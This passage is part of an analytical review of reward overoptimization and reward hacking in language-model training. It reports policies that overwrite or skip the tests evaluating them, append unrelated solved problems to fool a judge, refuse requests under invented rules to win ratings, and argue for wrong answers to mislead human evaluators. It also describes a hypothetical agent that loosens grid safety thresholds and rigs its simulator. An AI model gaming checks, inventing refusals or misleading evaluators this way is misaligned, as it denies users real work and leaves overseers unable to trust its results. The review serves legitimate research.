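*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) provides the longest record of repeated rounds. It describes 15 successive versions of the model behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators supplied new preferences throughout. After the public launch in July 2024, the team tested eight versions, each for a week, by randomly assigning users to the new model or the current one.

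Seven of the eight versions increased engagement, and the gains didn't shrink steadily. Among people who used the characters at all, use rose by 18.2% with version 11 and by 11.2% with version 14. This looks better than the plateau that Wolf and colleagues found after three rounds, but the two results are hard to compare because Meta's team also changed its data and training methods between versions, and because engagement measures how much people use a chatbot, which may differ from how good its answers are.

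With version 12, however, the amount of use fell by 2.9%, even though the reward model scored its responses above the previous version's on 70.7% of user prompts, compared with 50% to 65% for successful versions. On prompts from internal testing, the win rate was only 43.7%. Nie and colleagues concluded that they had optimized too hard against the reward model. They now aim for a win rate of about 60% and treat anything above 65% as a warning. The next three versions stayed within that limit, and engagement rose again.

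## Rubrics, verifiers and other rewards

Most of the proxies so far have been models trained on preference pairs. Developers now also train against graded checklists, programs that check answers, and judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. True quality rises and then falls under many of these rewards too. The evidence mostly shows this rise and fall against training steps or the number of samples, and doesn't test the 2022 formulas.

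### Checklists scored by a judge

A rubric is a list of yes-or-no criteria for one prompt, each with a weight. For a medical question, it might give 3 points for naming the right diagnosis, 2 for urging the patient to seek emergency care and 1 for mentioning the usual treatment. A language model judges which criteria a response meets, and the reward is the total weight of those criteria divided by the total weight of all the criteria. A response that gives the diagnosis and treatment but doesn't urge emergency care scores 4/6, or 0.67.

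Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained Qwen3 models on medical and science rubrics, with the inexpensive GPT-4o-mini as judge. Every 20 steps, they tested the policy on outside benchmarks that have their own rubrics. Both GPT-4o-mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the responses, and Sonnet's grades served as the gold score.

With medical rubrics and an 8-billion-parameter policy, the gold score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same responses climbed to 72%. In science, the gold score peaked at 67.5% and had fallen about 22 points by step 600. A constant bias in the gold judge would shift the whole curve, so it couldn't cause such a fall, but a bias that grew as the responses changed could. Late in training, the responses were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists. In science they all reached the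 length limit, so part of the fall there may come from answers being cut off.

The team's remedy, rubric dropout, ignores a random share of the criteria at each training step and scores all responses to a prompt on the rest. On average, this only shrinks the differences between responses, but it also adds noise, especially when a response's lead depends on one criterion. For example, if one response leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of four, dropping each criterion half the time reduces both leads to an average of 2 points, but the variance is 4 for the first lead and 1 for the second. Yang and colleagues suggest that this noise slows the learning of narrow shortcuts, but they offer this only as an intuition.

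Dropout hardly changed the peak but made the decline smaller. When the team dropped about half the criteria, the science policy's gold score averaged 57.4% over steps 400 to 600, compared with 50.4% without dropout. Even with dropout, the score fell about 16 points from its peak.

### What the checklist leaves out

Claude Sonnet 4.6 also graded against rubrics, so a fault that no criterion mentions would not lower the gold score. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated the judge's mistakes from the rubric's omissions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models from different developers provided the reference score.

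With the weak judge, the training score kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected grew from 39% to 65%. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians, the policy's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the strong judge, the share of wrongly credited criteria stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score was still rising when training ended.

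A better judge seemed to prevent the decline only when the panel could see the rubric. The panel preferred the medical policy trained against the strong judge to the original model on 85.8% of prompts when it saw the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it did not. On seven-point scales, training improved completeness by 1.1 points but reduced factual correctness by 0.9, conciseness by 2.9 and overall quality by 1.0.

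About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, and only about 9% penalized errors or unwanted content. Listing what an answer should include is easier than listing all the ways it could go wrong. The trained policy wrote longer responses with more factual claims, including more false ones. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which the proxy omits some of what people value, fits this case better than an ordinary reward model does. The comparison without rubrics covers only the start and end of training, so it can't show whether quality rose before it fell.

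Mahmoud and colleagues also found a stopping signal that needs no outside judge. They sampled responses from the policy with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those responses were under the policy without the rubric. This gap narrowed early in training, as the policy's responses without the rubric became more like its responses with it. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak, whereas the weak judge's own score did not indicate that training should stop.

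### Errors among the best responses

Best-of-n sampling can fail when a reward model misranks only the top responses, as Khalaf and colleagues found. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, show that accuracy among the best responses also matters most in training with a KL penalty. They rank the reference policy's responses by true reward, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The proxy's scores u are also spread evenly from 0 to 1, but may put the responses in the wrong order. The best policy under a KL penalty of strength k then has

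average true reward = average of (true rank × exp(u/k)) / average of exp(u/k)

where both averages are over the reference policy's responses. The KL divergence depends only on k, whatever mistakes the proxy makes. At k = 0.1, optimization favours a response with the highest proxy score over one with the lowest by a factor of about 22,000, so mistakes about poor responses hardly matter. The table applies the formula to a proxy that ranks every response correctly and to proxies that reverse the order within the worst or best half:

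| k | KL divergence in nats | Correct ranking | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No optimization | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| 0.02 | 2.9 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

Only the proxy that misranks the best half produces a rise and then a fall.

To make the rubrics more accurate on strong responses, the team showed GPT-4.1 two strong responses to a prompt and had it revise the rubric to capture what distinguished them. The original rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's own preferences on 40.3% of pairs of strong responses, counting ties as errors, and on 66.2% of pairs of weaker ones. After four rounds of revision with varied strong responses, agreement rose to 47.9% and 69.8%. In healthcare, the policy trained with the revised rubrics had a win rate of 34.4% against a fixed opponent, compared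 with 21.7% for the policy trained with the original ones.

In longer runs, policies trained on the original rubrics peaked early, then declined rapidly, while the refined rubrics delayed the decline until late in training. The team plotted these curves but didn't fit a formula to them. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the win rates, so it could have missed errors in its own rubrics, but scores on benchmarks with expert-written rubrics showed the same pattern.

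But accuracy on strong pairs doesn't explain every difference. Rubrics refined with four pairs from a single strong model were slightly more accurate on strong pairs, at 49.2%, but gave a lower win rate, at 31.4%.

### Best-of-n with answers that can be checked

Mathematics problems don't need a gold judge because each answer is right or wrong. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 solutions per problem from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and used a general-purpose reward model to choose among them. On grade-school problems, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% with 512 samples, only about 5.2 nats from the reference policy.

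Their remedy, which they call caution, lowers the scores of unusual responses. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features from typical responses. The network predicts poorly when a response is unlike those it trained on, so its error serves as a warning:

cautious score = reward model's score − λ × prediction error

Unlike the cautious rules for ensembles, this needs only one reward model. The table gives the peak accuracy and the accuracy at n = 512, in percent:

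| Problems | Reward model alone | Reward model with caution | Caution alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grade-school maths | 79.3 → 71.5 | 82.6 → 81.1 | 81.3 → 80.3 |
| Competition maths | 11.5 → 8.5 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 13.6 → 11.9 |
| Varied reasoning tasks | 17.3 → 1.7 | 18.5 → 11.0 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

Caution carried over to other tasks even though the small network had trained only on grade-school problems. But on the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical response worked best. The reward model was evidently a poor basis for choosing responses there, and much of caution's benefit may have come from reducing the reward model's influence. Caution also can't correct a reward model that overrates ordinary-looking responses.

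### Best-of-n for robots

Some robots run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Such a model can propose several movements, and a simulator can predict their results and pick the best. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) added known errors to this simulator. They misplaced objects by about 10 centimetres, or made the simulated arm respond too strongly or too weakly. They used an unaltered simulator as the ground truth, and also recorded whether the robot completed its task safely.

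In some tasks, more candidates led to worse results. With an over-responsive simulated arm, safe completion of the hardest tasks involving human hands fell from 82% with 30 candidates to 70% with 75. For handing over a soda can with misplaced objects, it fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75. Each soda-can figure comes from ten attempts, so this was a drop from five successes to one. The team selected these examples because they showed the effect strongly.

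Across all 60 cases and all the errors, increasing the number of candidates from 1 to 75 still raised safe completion from 43.8% to 47.0%. A perfect simulator would have raised it to 49.8%. With misplaced objects, the rate at 75 candidates was 44.5%, so these errors cancelled nearly all the benefit of selection but didn't make the average result worse than with 1 candidate.

Khattar and colleagues also counted the chosen movements that were unsafe but that the simulator had predicted to be safe. With misplaced objects, this count rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75, even though a rule rejected every movement predicted to be unsafe. Choosing at random among the high-scoring candidates, instead of always taking the top one, helped modestly, raising safe completion with the over-responsive arm from 47.8% to 52.2%.

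### Judges that reason before scoring

In the story-writing experiments by Raychev and colleagues, judges that reasoned before deciding agreed with the gold judge more often than direct judges did at every size tested. But policies trained against direct judges reached higher peak ratings in seven of eight matched settings, and their peaks were 126 Elo points higher on average across all eight. Policies trained against reasoning judges also lost more after the peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60.

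More training could make a reasoning judge more accurate but less useful. One judge with 4 billion parameters was 79.2% accurate after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, yet the earlier version led to better stories. Reasoning itself may not explain why the reasoning judges did worse than the direct judges, because the team trained the two kinds with different methods. The gold judge was itself a direct judge from the same model family, which may have favoured the direct judges. A larger model from that family rated the policies trained with direct judges higher in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is inconclusive. The team fitted peak quality as a function of policy size and judge size, but not of KL divergence.

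When Liu and colleagues trained policies with reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising instead of declining, with a rapid climb after about 700 to 1,000 steps. But when they read the most successful policy's responses, they found that it had learned to fool the gold judge too. It refused the user's request, invented a rule forbidding the request, and added a note praising the refusal.

The trick also worked on a different judge. On the creative-writing part of the Arena-Hard benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this policy's responses to those of Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time, though the policy had only 8 billion parameters. Its training judge had learned from the gold judge's written reasoning, and reasoning judges trained without it produced the usual decline. Copying that reasoning may have given the training judge more of the gold judge's weaknesses.

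*ScalePRM* (2025) describes a cruder exploit in mathematics, where test answers served as the ground truth. A reasoning judge checked solutions step by step, and policies learned to append an unrelated, already solved problem. The judge graded that problem instead of the real one, so the policies received perfect rewards while their test accuracy was close to zero.

### Exploits that appear suddenly

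Gao and colleagues' formulas describe a gradual decline, but exploits can also appear abruptly. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) had already observed this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, which tested agents of varying capability in simulated environments such as traffic control. In one environment, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway. The proxy reward was the average speed of all cars, while the true goal was a short average journey time. Smaller models merged, but larger ones stopped the car on the slip road because merging slowed the more numerous cars already on the motorway. The proxy reward rose, but the car never completed its journey. A developer who had tested only smaller models would have seen no decline from which to predict this failure.

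Abrupt changes also happen during training. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a policy a bonus of 0.5 whenever its response had a particular feature, such as certain words or praise for itself. They treated the judge's score without the bonus as the true reward. In six of eight runs, the policy began to exploit the bonus between steps 68 and 478. In five of those six, the feature then became at least 40% more common within 100 steps.

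When exploitation began depended on how often the rewarded feature occurred in good responses early in training. In one dataset, the rewarded words were slightly more common in successful responses, and exploitation began at step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful responses, and its exploitation began at step 478. Ordinary training had probably spread the rewarded words before the bonus itself affected the policy.

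### Programs that check the answer

Automatic checkers can also accept wrong answers, even though a policy can't raise its score by flattering them. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) survey 58 studies of such errors and conclude that whether a policy can learn to trigger an error matters more than how often the error occurs.

Random errors mostly slow learning. If a checker accepts a fraction a of wrong answers and rejects a fraction b of right ones, a simple theory predicts that the policy learns in proportion to

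J = 1 − a − b

With a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the model learns at 70% of the normal speed. If J is negative, it learns to give wrong answers. Code-generation experiments agree with the predicted direction, although wrongly accepted answers do more harm than wrongly rejected ones at the same J.

Errors that a policy can trigger are more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Egashira and others in which the checker accepted any answer containing a chosen word or phrase. When the word was "python", accuracy on arithmetic tasks ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for a correct checker. When the trigger was "Certainly" at the start of the answer, accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The policy didn't exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The loss in accuracy followed the product of the trigger's advantage and how often the policy used it before training. This relation is quantitative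 but depends on the particular flaw, not on the distance from the reference policy.

Whether a run collapses can also depend on chance. Li and others trained a policy on mathematics with ten random seeds, using a judge that answered only yes or no. Five of the runs collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers, which the judge accepted. An average over the ten runs would show a partial decline and hide the fact that only half of them collapsed.

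In programming, the checker is usually a set of unit tests, which run the code and compare its output with the expected result. Incomplete tests can accept wrong programs. An automated attacker that made repeated attempts at tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs, found a repair known to be incorrect that still passed the tests for 28.5% of the tasks. Accepting wrong programs doesn't always harm training, though. In one comparison, incomplete tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on other problems by only 0.2.

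The damage can be much greater if a policy can change the tests. Wu and others trained policies that could overwrite the program evaluating them. Early attempts to do so failed and the policies returned to solving the problems, but later attempts succeeded. One policy ended up tampering with the evaluator 99.9% of the time and solving 1.2% of the problems. In similar experiments by Khalifa and others, most policies never learned to cheat, but those that did came to cheat in 80% to 90% of attempts.

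AI labs have reported such exploits in their own models, but mostly as examples or rates. In March 2025 OpenAI described a reasoning model that learned, while training on programming tasks, to exit before all the tests had run or to skip the tests. Anthropic's reports on its Claude models give the rates at which finished models write code that passes the tests without solving the problem. A rate for a finished model doesn't show whether the model's real performance was rising, level or falling when it learned the exploit.

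## What the measurement left out of Goodhart's law

To measure Goodhart's law, Gao and colleagues had to replace its loose terms with quantities they could compute, and these replacements narrowed the law.

| In the proverb | In the 2022 experiment | What the replacement leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure on the measure | KL divergence from the reference policy | The direction of the change and the effort behind it |
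| The true goal | The score of a larger reward model | Any difference between that score and what people want |
| Failure of the measure | A fall in the average gold reward | How much harm the worst responses do |
| People who respond to the target | A policy that trains against a fixed reward model | Any change in how the measure relates to the goal |

The average gold reward can rise even when optimization causes a serious failure on some prompts. Suppose optimization raises the gold reward by 0.5 on 999 prompts out of 1,000 and lowers it by 100 on the last one. The average still rises by about 0.4.

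A gold model probably couldn't register such a large loss anyway, because it learns from comparisons. Its scores reflect how consistently people prefer one response to another, not how much depends on the choice. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 5 points already means a 99.3% chance of being preferred. People will almost always prefer a good answer to either a clumsy one or a dangerous one, so the clumsy and dangerous answers can end up with similar scores.

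### A gold model in place of people

The 2022 curves show what happens when a proxy differs from the gold model that labelled its training data. Gao and colleagues point out a second mismatch, between the labels and what people want, and call its absence from their experiments the main limitation of their work. For example, a labeller may choose a response that only appears to do what the labeller intended, as happened in an earlier experiment when a robotic hand trained on human feedback only appeared to grasp a ball. Gao and colleagues also warn that results with a gold model might not carry over to people, because reward models may make many of the same errors.

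Some later studies are less cautious. Wolf and colleagues justify replacing human labellers with a gold model by pointing to the model's much larger size. *APLOT* (2025), which proposes a way to train reward models, treats the average gold score as the "true quality" of the answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) measures a proxy's accuracy by how often it agrees with the gold model, which is either an 8-billion-parameter reward model or GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model.

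Nguyen and colleagues offer better evidence, since their gold model predicted 75.2% of the choices in their validation data. That is a respectable rate, about as often as human judges agreed with each other in earlier projects. But the figure comes from ordinary preference data, so we can infer little from it about how well the model judges responses from a heavily optimized policy, where the curve turns down.

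Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used human ratings as the true score, but only for very light optimization. They took summaries, translations and stories that several people had already rated, and gave more weight to those with high proxy scores, as the best policy under a KL penalty would. For small d, they prove that the average human rating then changes by approximately

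gain = A × d + B × d²

A is 1.41 times the correlation between proxy scores and human ratings, times the standard deviation of the ratings. If the correlation is perfect, A × d is Mroueh's ceiling. The equation has the same form as the 2022 formula for best-of-n sampling, with α = A and β = −B. For this kind of reweighting, the form holds near the start for almost any proxy and any true score, so a good fit there is weak evidence about Goodhart's law. The 2022 formula also fits well at larger distances, which is more informative.

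Choi and colleagues estimated A and B from 30% of the texts and predicted the gain on the rest more accurately than with A alone. They tested distances only up to 0.10 nats, which is less than the 0.19 nats that result from choosing the better of two responses. They also caution that a negative B means gains are slowing and doesn't predict an eventual fall.

### When people approve of wrong answers

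Even human ratings can differ from the goal. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared whether answers were correct with whether people thought they were. The study used PPO to train policies on two tasks with known answers. In one, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs.

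The experiments on story questions used two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot preferences. For the programs, the reward was whether the code passed the two easiest tests, because a pilot study had found that people usually checked programs with a few simple tests. This reward correlated with the evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, and the evaluators' verdicts correlated with each other at 0.63.

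The evaluators had three minutes for each story question and ten for each program. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in three minutes. The table shows the change in how often evaluators judged an answer correct, and how often they accepted a wrong answer before and after training:

| Task and training reward | Change in approval, in percentage points | Wrong answers accepted |
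| --- | --- | --- |
| Stories, general reward model | +9.4 | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed; *The Policy Cliff* (2025) reports that it fell by 1.8 points with the general reward model. The trained policies invented or selected evidence for wrong answers and argued for them more consistently. Their programs were harder to read, and wrong ones often passed the evaluators' own tests. In one example, the trained policy's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original policy's program.

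A gold model trained on these evaluators' judgements would probably have shown steady improvement, so it would not have revealed overoptimization in the 2022 sense.

The training set-up was unusual, though. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2026) examined the code and found that the reward models for the story questions weren't given the stories. The policy received only the beginning of each story, and GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked enough information to answer the question. In the paper's rerun of the experiment with the general reward model, the policy learned to answer with the same letter about 98% of the time. The policy had little opportunity to learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could score only how convincing an argument sounded.

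They then gave both models the full stories, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the training reward rose. Shortening the stories therefore explains most of the lack of improvement, but the original decline also depended on the older model or how it was prompted.

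Chandna and colleagues reran only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the human study. They found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task had been cut short, a less severe flaw. Wen's team replied that the missing information was intentional, because real evaluators often can't check everything either. That is a fair description of the evaluators, but it doesn't explain why the policy should be unable to read the story. The original experiment still shows that people can approve of a policy more without its answers improving, but it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect.

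Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) make a similar complaint in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*. They argue that many studies attributing human-like misbehaviour to AI systems need stronger evidence before they can support critical safety decisions. Fluri is a coauthor of both critiques.

Other evidence suggests the problem is real. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports that RLHF increased the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. In a marketplace test, RLHF also increased four kinds of misleading language, including unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

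The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model extremely flattering. When a user said they felt like both a god and a prophet, it replied, "That's incredibly powerful." Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for users' feedback has misled users in deployed systems. Their doubts are about training on the judgements of paid annotators, which the 2022 experiment imitated.

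### The same distance, different changes

KL divergence is a poor way to compare methods, and it can also mislead when applied to a single policy. Gao and colleagues note that a small, well-targeted change can substantially alter a policy's behaviour, and that a large change may not increase its reward.

Harmless changes, like the earlier shift in spelling, add to the KL divergence. If a policy makes 40 independent two-way choices of spelling or phrasing in each answer, shifting all of them from an even split to 90% for one option adds 14.7 nats. A policy that writes answers twice as long can add twice as much KL divergence through the same kind of change.

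The opposite case is more worrying. The divergence is an average over prompts, so a policy that moves 20 nats on one prompt in 1,000 and stays the same on the others moves only 0.02 nats overall. On a plot, it would appear almost at the starting point, even if its answers to those rare prompts had become dangerous.

Choi and colleagues found a gap between ideal and actual optimization even at small KL divergences. When they trained a model with DPO, its gain, as scored by a reward model rather than by people, was about half of what ideal reweighting would have achieved at the same divergence.

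The choice of unit also affects the conclusions. PPO looks slower than best-of-n sampling when progress is counted per nat, but it could look faster per unit of computation, because best-of-n sampling needs so many responses to move as far as PPO.

In ordinary use, "pressure" on a measure suggests how hard someone is trying to raise it. KL divergence measures how much the policy has changed, regardless of effort, so a more efficient optimizer could find more flaws in the reward model at the same KL divergence.

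### A target that nobody responds to

Goodhart's original example involved banks, businesses and households, whose behaviour could change when a central bank began to target the money supply. In the 2022 experiment, optimization changes which texts the policy writes, but the gold model always gives the same text the same score.

*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) makes this distinction for rules that make decisions about people. Suppose a lender finds that people who make many phone calls usually repay their loans, and starts lending on that basis. If the next applicants come from a region where everyone calls more, the rule may fail because the lender has never dealt with such people. But if applicants learn the rule and make extra calls to get a loan, a high number of calls no longer predicts repayment as it did. More of the old data would help with the first problem but not the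 second. The paper's method models how people will respond to a rule and chooses one that still works after they respond.

The 2022 study left out the adversarial type of Goodhart's law, one of four types. Gao and colleagues suggest that it may cause sudden changes that break the trends in their curves. Some later policies have come closer to it by inventing rules that impressed a judge or by overwriting the program that tested them. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) also cites reasoning models that inferred they couldn't win at chess by legal play, then exploited flaws in the chess program's environment to record a win. None of this work produced a formula comparable to those from 2022.

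People respond to targets in AI development. Wen and colleagues note that companies use crowdsourced ratings to evaluate, train and advertise their models. A company that trains for a higher rating is much like a university that expects every student to get an upper-second-class degree. Deployed models can also change their users, as when a recommendation system alters what people want to watch. Maier and colleagues leave such feedback out of their analysis because they consider research on it too preliminary.

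### Magnitudes for a narrower law

Gao and colleagues present their experiment as a careful measurement of an effect that others had often seen. They want to know its size so that developers can predict how far they can safely optimize against a learned model. Later work supports the value of measuring it. The 2022 formula implied equal gains from every round of retraining, which Wolf and colleagues could test, and they found that the gains shrank. Goodhart's law as a proverb is too imprecise to be disproved this way. Disagreements about ensembles likewise became questions about how far a curve falls.

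Wen and colleagues argue that earlier research on reward hacking mostly studied the narrower problem of policies that exploit the reward used in training. They consider this easier and less harmful than misleading people, because people can recognize and reject the bad responses. They are writing about the field in general, but their description fits the 2022 experiment by Gao and colleagues, who introduce overoptimization as a problem with "static learned models" and attribute the decline mainly to responses unlike the training data.

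The curves measure only how learned scorers fail on unfamiliar responses. That failure is a practical problem for anyone who trains against such a scorer, but the numbers can't be applied to central banks or to a policy that has learned to deceive its evaluators.

In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman proposed that a concept means nothing more than the operations used to measure it. On this view, length measured with a rod and length measured with light are two concepts, and scientists need evidence before they can treat them as one. Overoptimization measured with a gold model and overoptimization measured with human judgments would also be two concepts, and it would make no sense to ask whether the gold model was wrong.

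Few philosophers now accept the view in this strict form, since scientists often find that an instrument is wrong and improve it. But checking an instrument is hard when no better one exists. In *Inventing Temperature* (2004), the philosopher Hasok Chang describes how the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault, who couldn't compare thermometers with the true temperature, tested in the 1840s whether thermometers of the same kind agreed with each other. Mercury thermometers made of different glass agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water, where the makers had fixed the scale, but differed by several degrees at much higher temperatures.

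Comparisons between judges of language models have given similar results. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimization with a judge that had not learned from the proxies' preference data. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a panel strongly preferred the optimized policy when it could see the rubric and the original model when it couldn't. A rise followed by a fall has appeared with human judges, gold models and known answers, so it doesn't depend on one kind of judge. The values of α and β and the position of the peak have not been shown to hold for any judge other than the one that produced them.

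### What the curves imply about catastrophe

Maier and colleagues use Goodhart's law to argue for a fixed limit on how strongly developers optimize general-purpose AI. They reason that nobody can write down the true goal, so nobody can find in advance the point beyond which optimization does harm. The 2022 experiment doesn't refute this, because it used a gold model in place of the true goal.

Their argument is weaker where they treat it as a plausible default that strong optimization will make the true outcome steadily worse. They base this partly on theorems by El-Mhamdi and Hoang and by Majka and El-Mhamdi, but those theorems imply it only under certain conditions, such as very large errors being common enough. Kwa and colleagues found no sign of such errors in the open reward models they tested, and nobody has measured them for more general goals.

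Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, state the danger more precisely. They consider a very capable agent that knows its environment and maximizes a fixed proxy reward for outcomes. They define catastrophe with two baselines:

- The contemporary value is the best average true reward that a policy can achieve without any information about the environment or the true goal. An untrained robot that falls over and lies still is useless but harmless.
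- The primordial value is the best average true reward from fully optimizing a reward function unrelated to the true goal. A superintelligent robot that maximized an arbitrary function of its camera images might rearrange the world disastrously.

A catastrophe is an average true reward below some threshold T between these two values. Their main theorem gives a minimum for how much information about the true goal the proxy must contain to avoid one:

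information ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome. D is the KL divergence between two weighted coins, one that lands heads with probability T and one that lands heads with probability v. v is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the true reward that produces it.

With invented values of T = 0.5 and v = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 4 million bits. One comparison supplies at most one bit, so this would take at least 4 million comparisons. The number is large because the designer has to identify many safe outcomes without knowing which outcomes will be attainable.

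Marklund and colleagues suggest that the real requirement could be millions or billions of terabytes, since describing a single outcome in full might take terabytes. But by their own analysis, D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how much data it takes to describe them. If one outcome in a million is safe, about 20 bits are enough to identify a safe one.

The theorem also assumes that learning the true reward of one outcome reveals nothing about the reward of any other. Aouad and colleagues made a similar assumption, although their reward models clearly generalized to new responses. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to groups of outcomes with the same true reward. They argue the requirement may stay just as high, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable or unattainable together.

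If they aren't, the requirement can almost disappear. Suppose a group contains a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being attainable. The chance that at least one is attainable is then 63%, and the minimum falls from 4 million bits to about 6. The theorem's practical importance depends heavily on which assumption is closer to the truth.

A second theorem, called Goldilocks' law, shows that limited optimization can still help. However little information a proxy is allowed to contain, some proxy and some limited amount of optimization do better than the contemporary value, as long as the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in how well they turn out. The theorem shows that a suitable proxy exists, but not whether a particular reward model is suitable or how far a developer could optimize it.

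Together, the two theorems describe a pattern like that of the 2022 curves, in which light optimization helps and strong optimization does harm. But the curves start from a reference policy already trained on human writing, so a negative gold reward would mean only that the answers were worse than that policy's. The experiment did not include a power grid or anything similar that an answer could damage.

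Marklund and colleagues give the example of a coding agent rewarded for reducing outages on a power grid. The agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then changes the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. This takes competence, and an agent that acted at random would probably do little harm. The 2022 experiment compared only two sizes of policy, and neither could act on the world, so its curves can't show how the danger grows with competence.

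Most language models also stop learning before release. Marklund and colleagues note that a model like this isn't explicitly optimizing a reward while people use it, and they leave to future work when such a model is safe.
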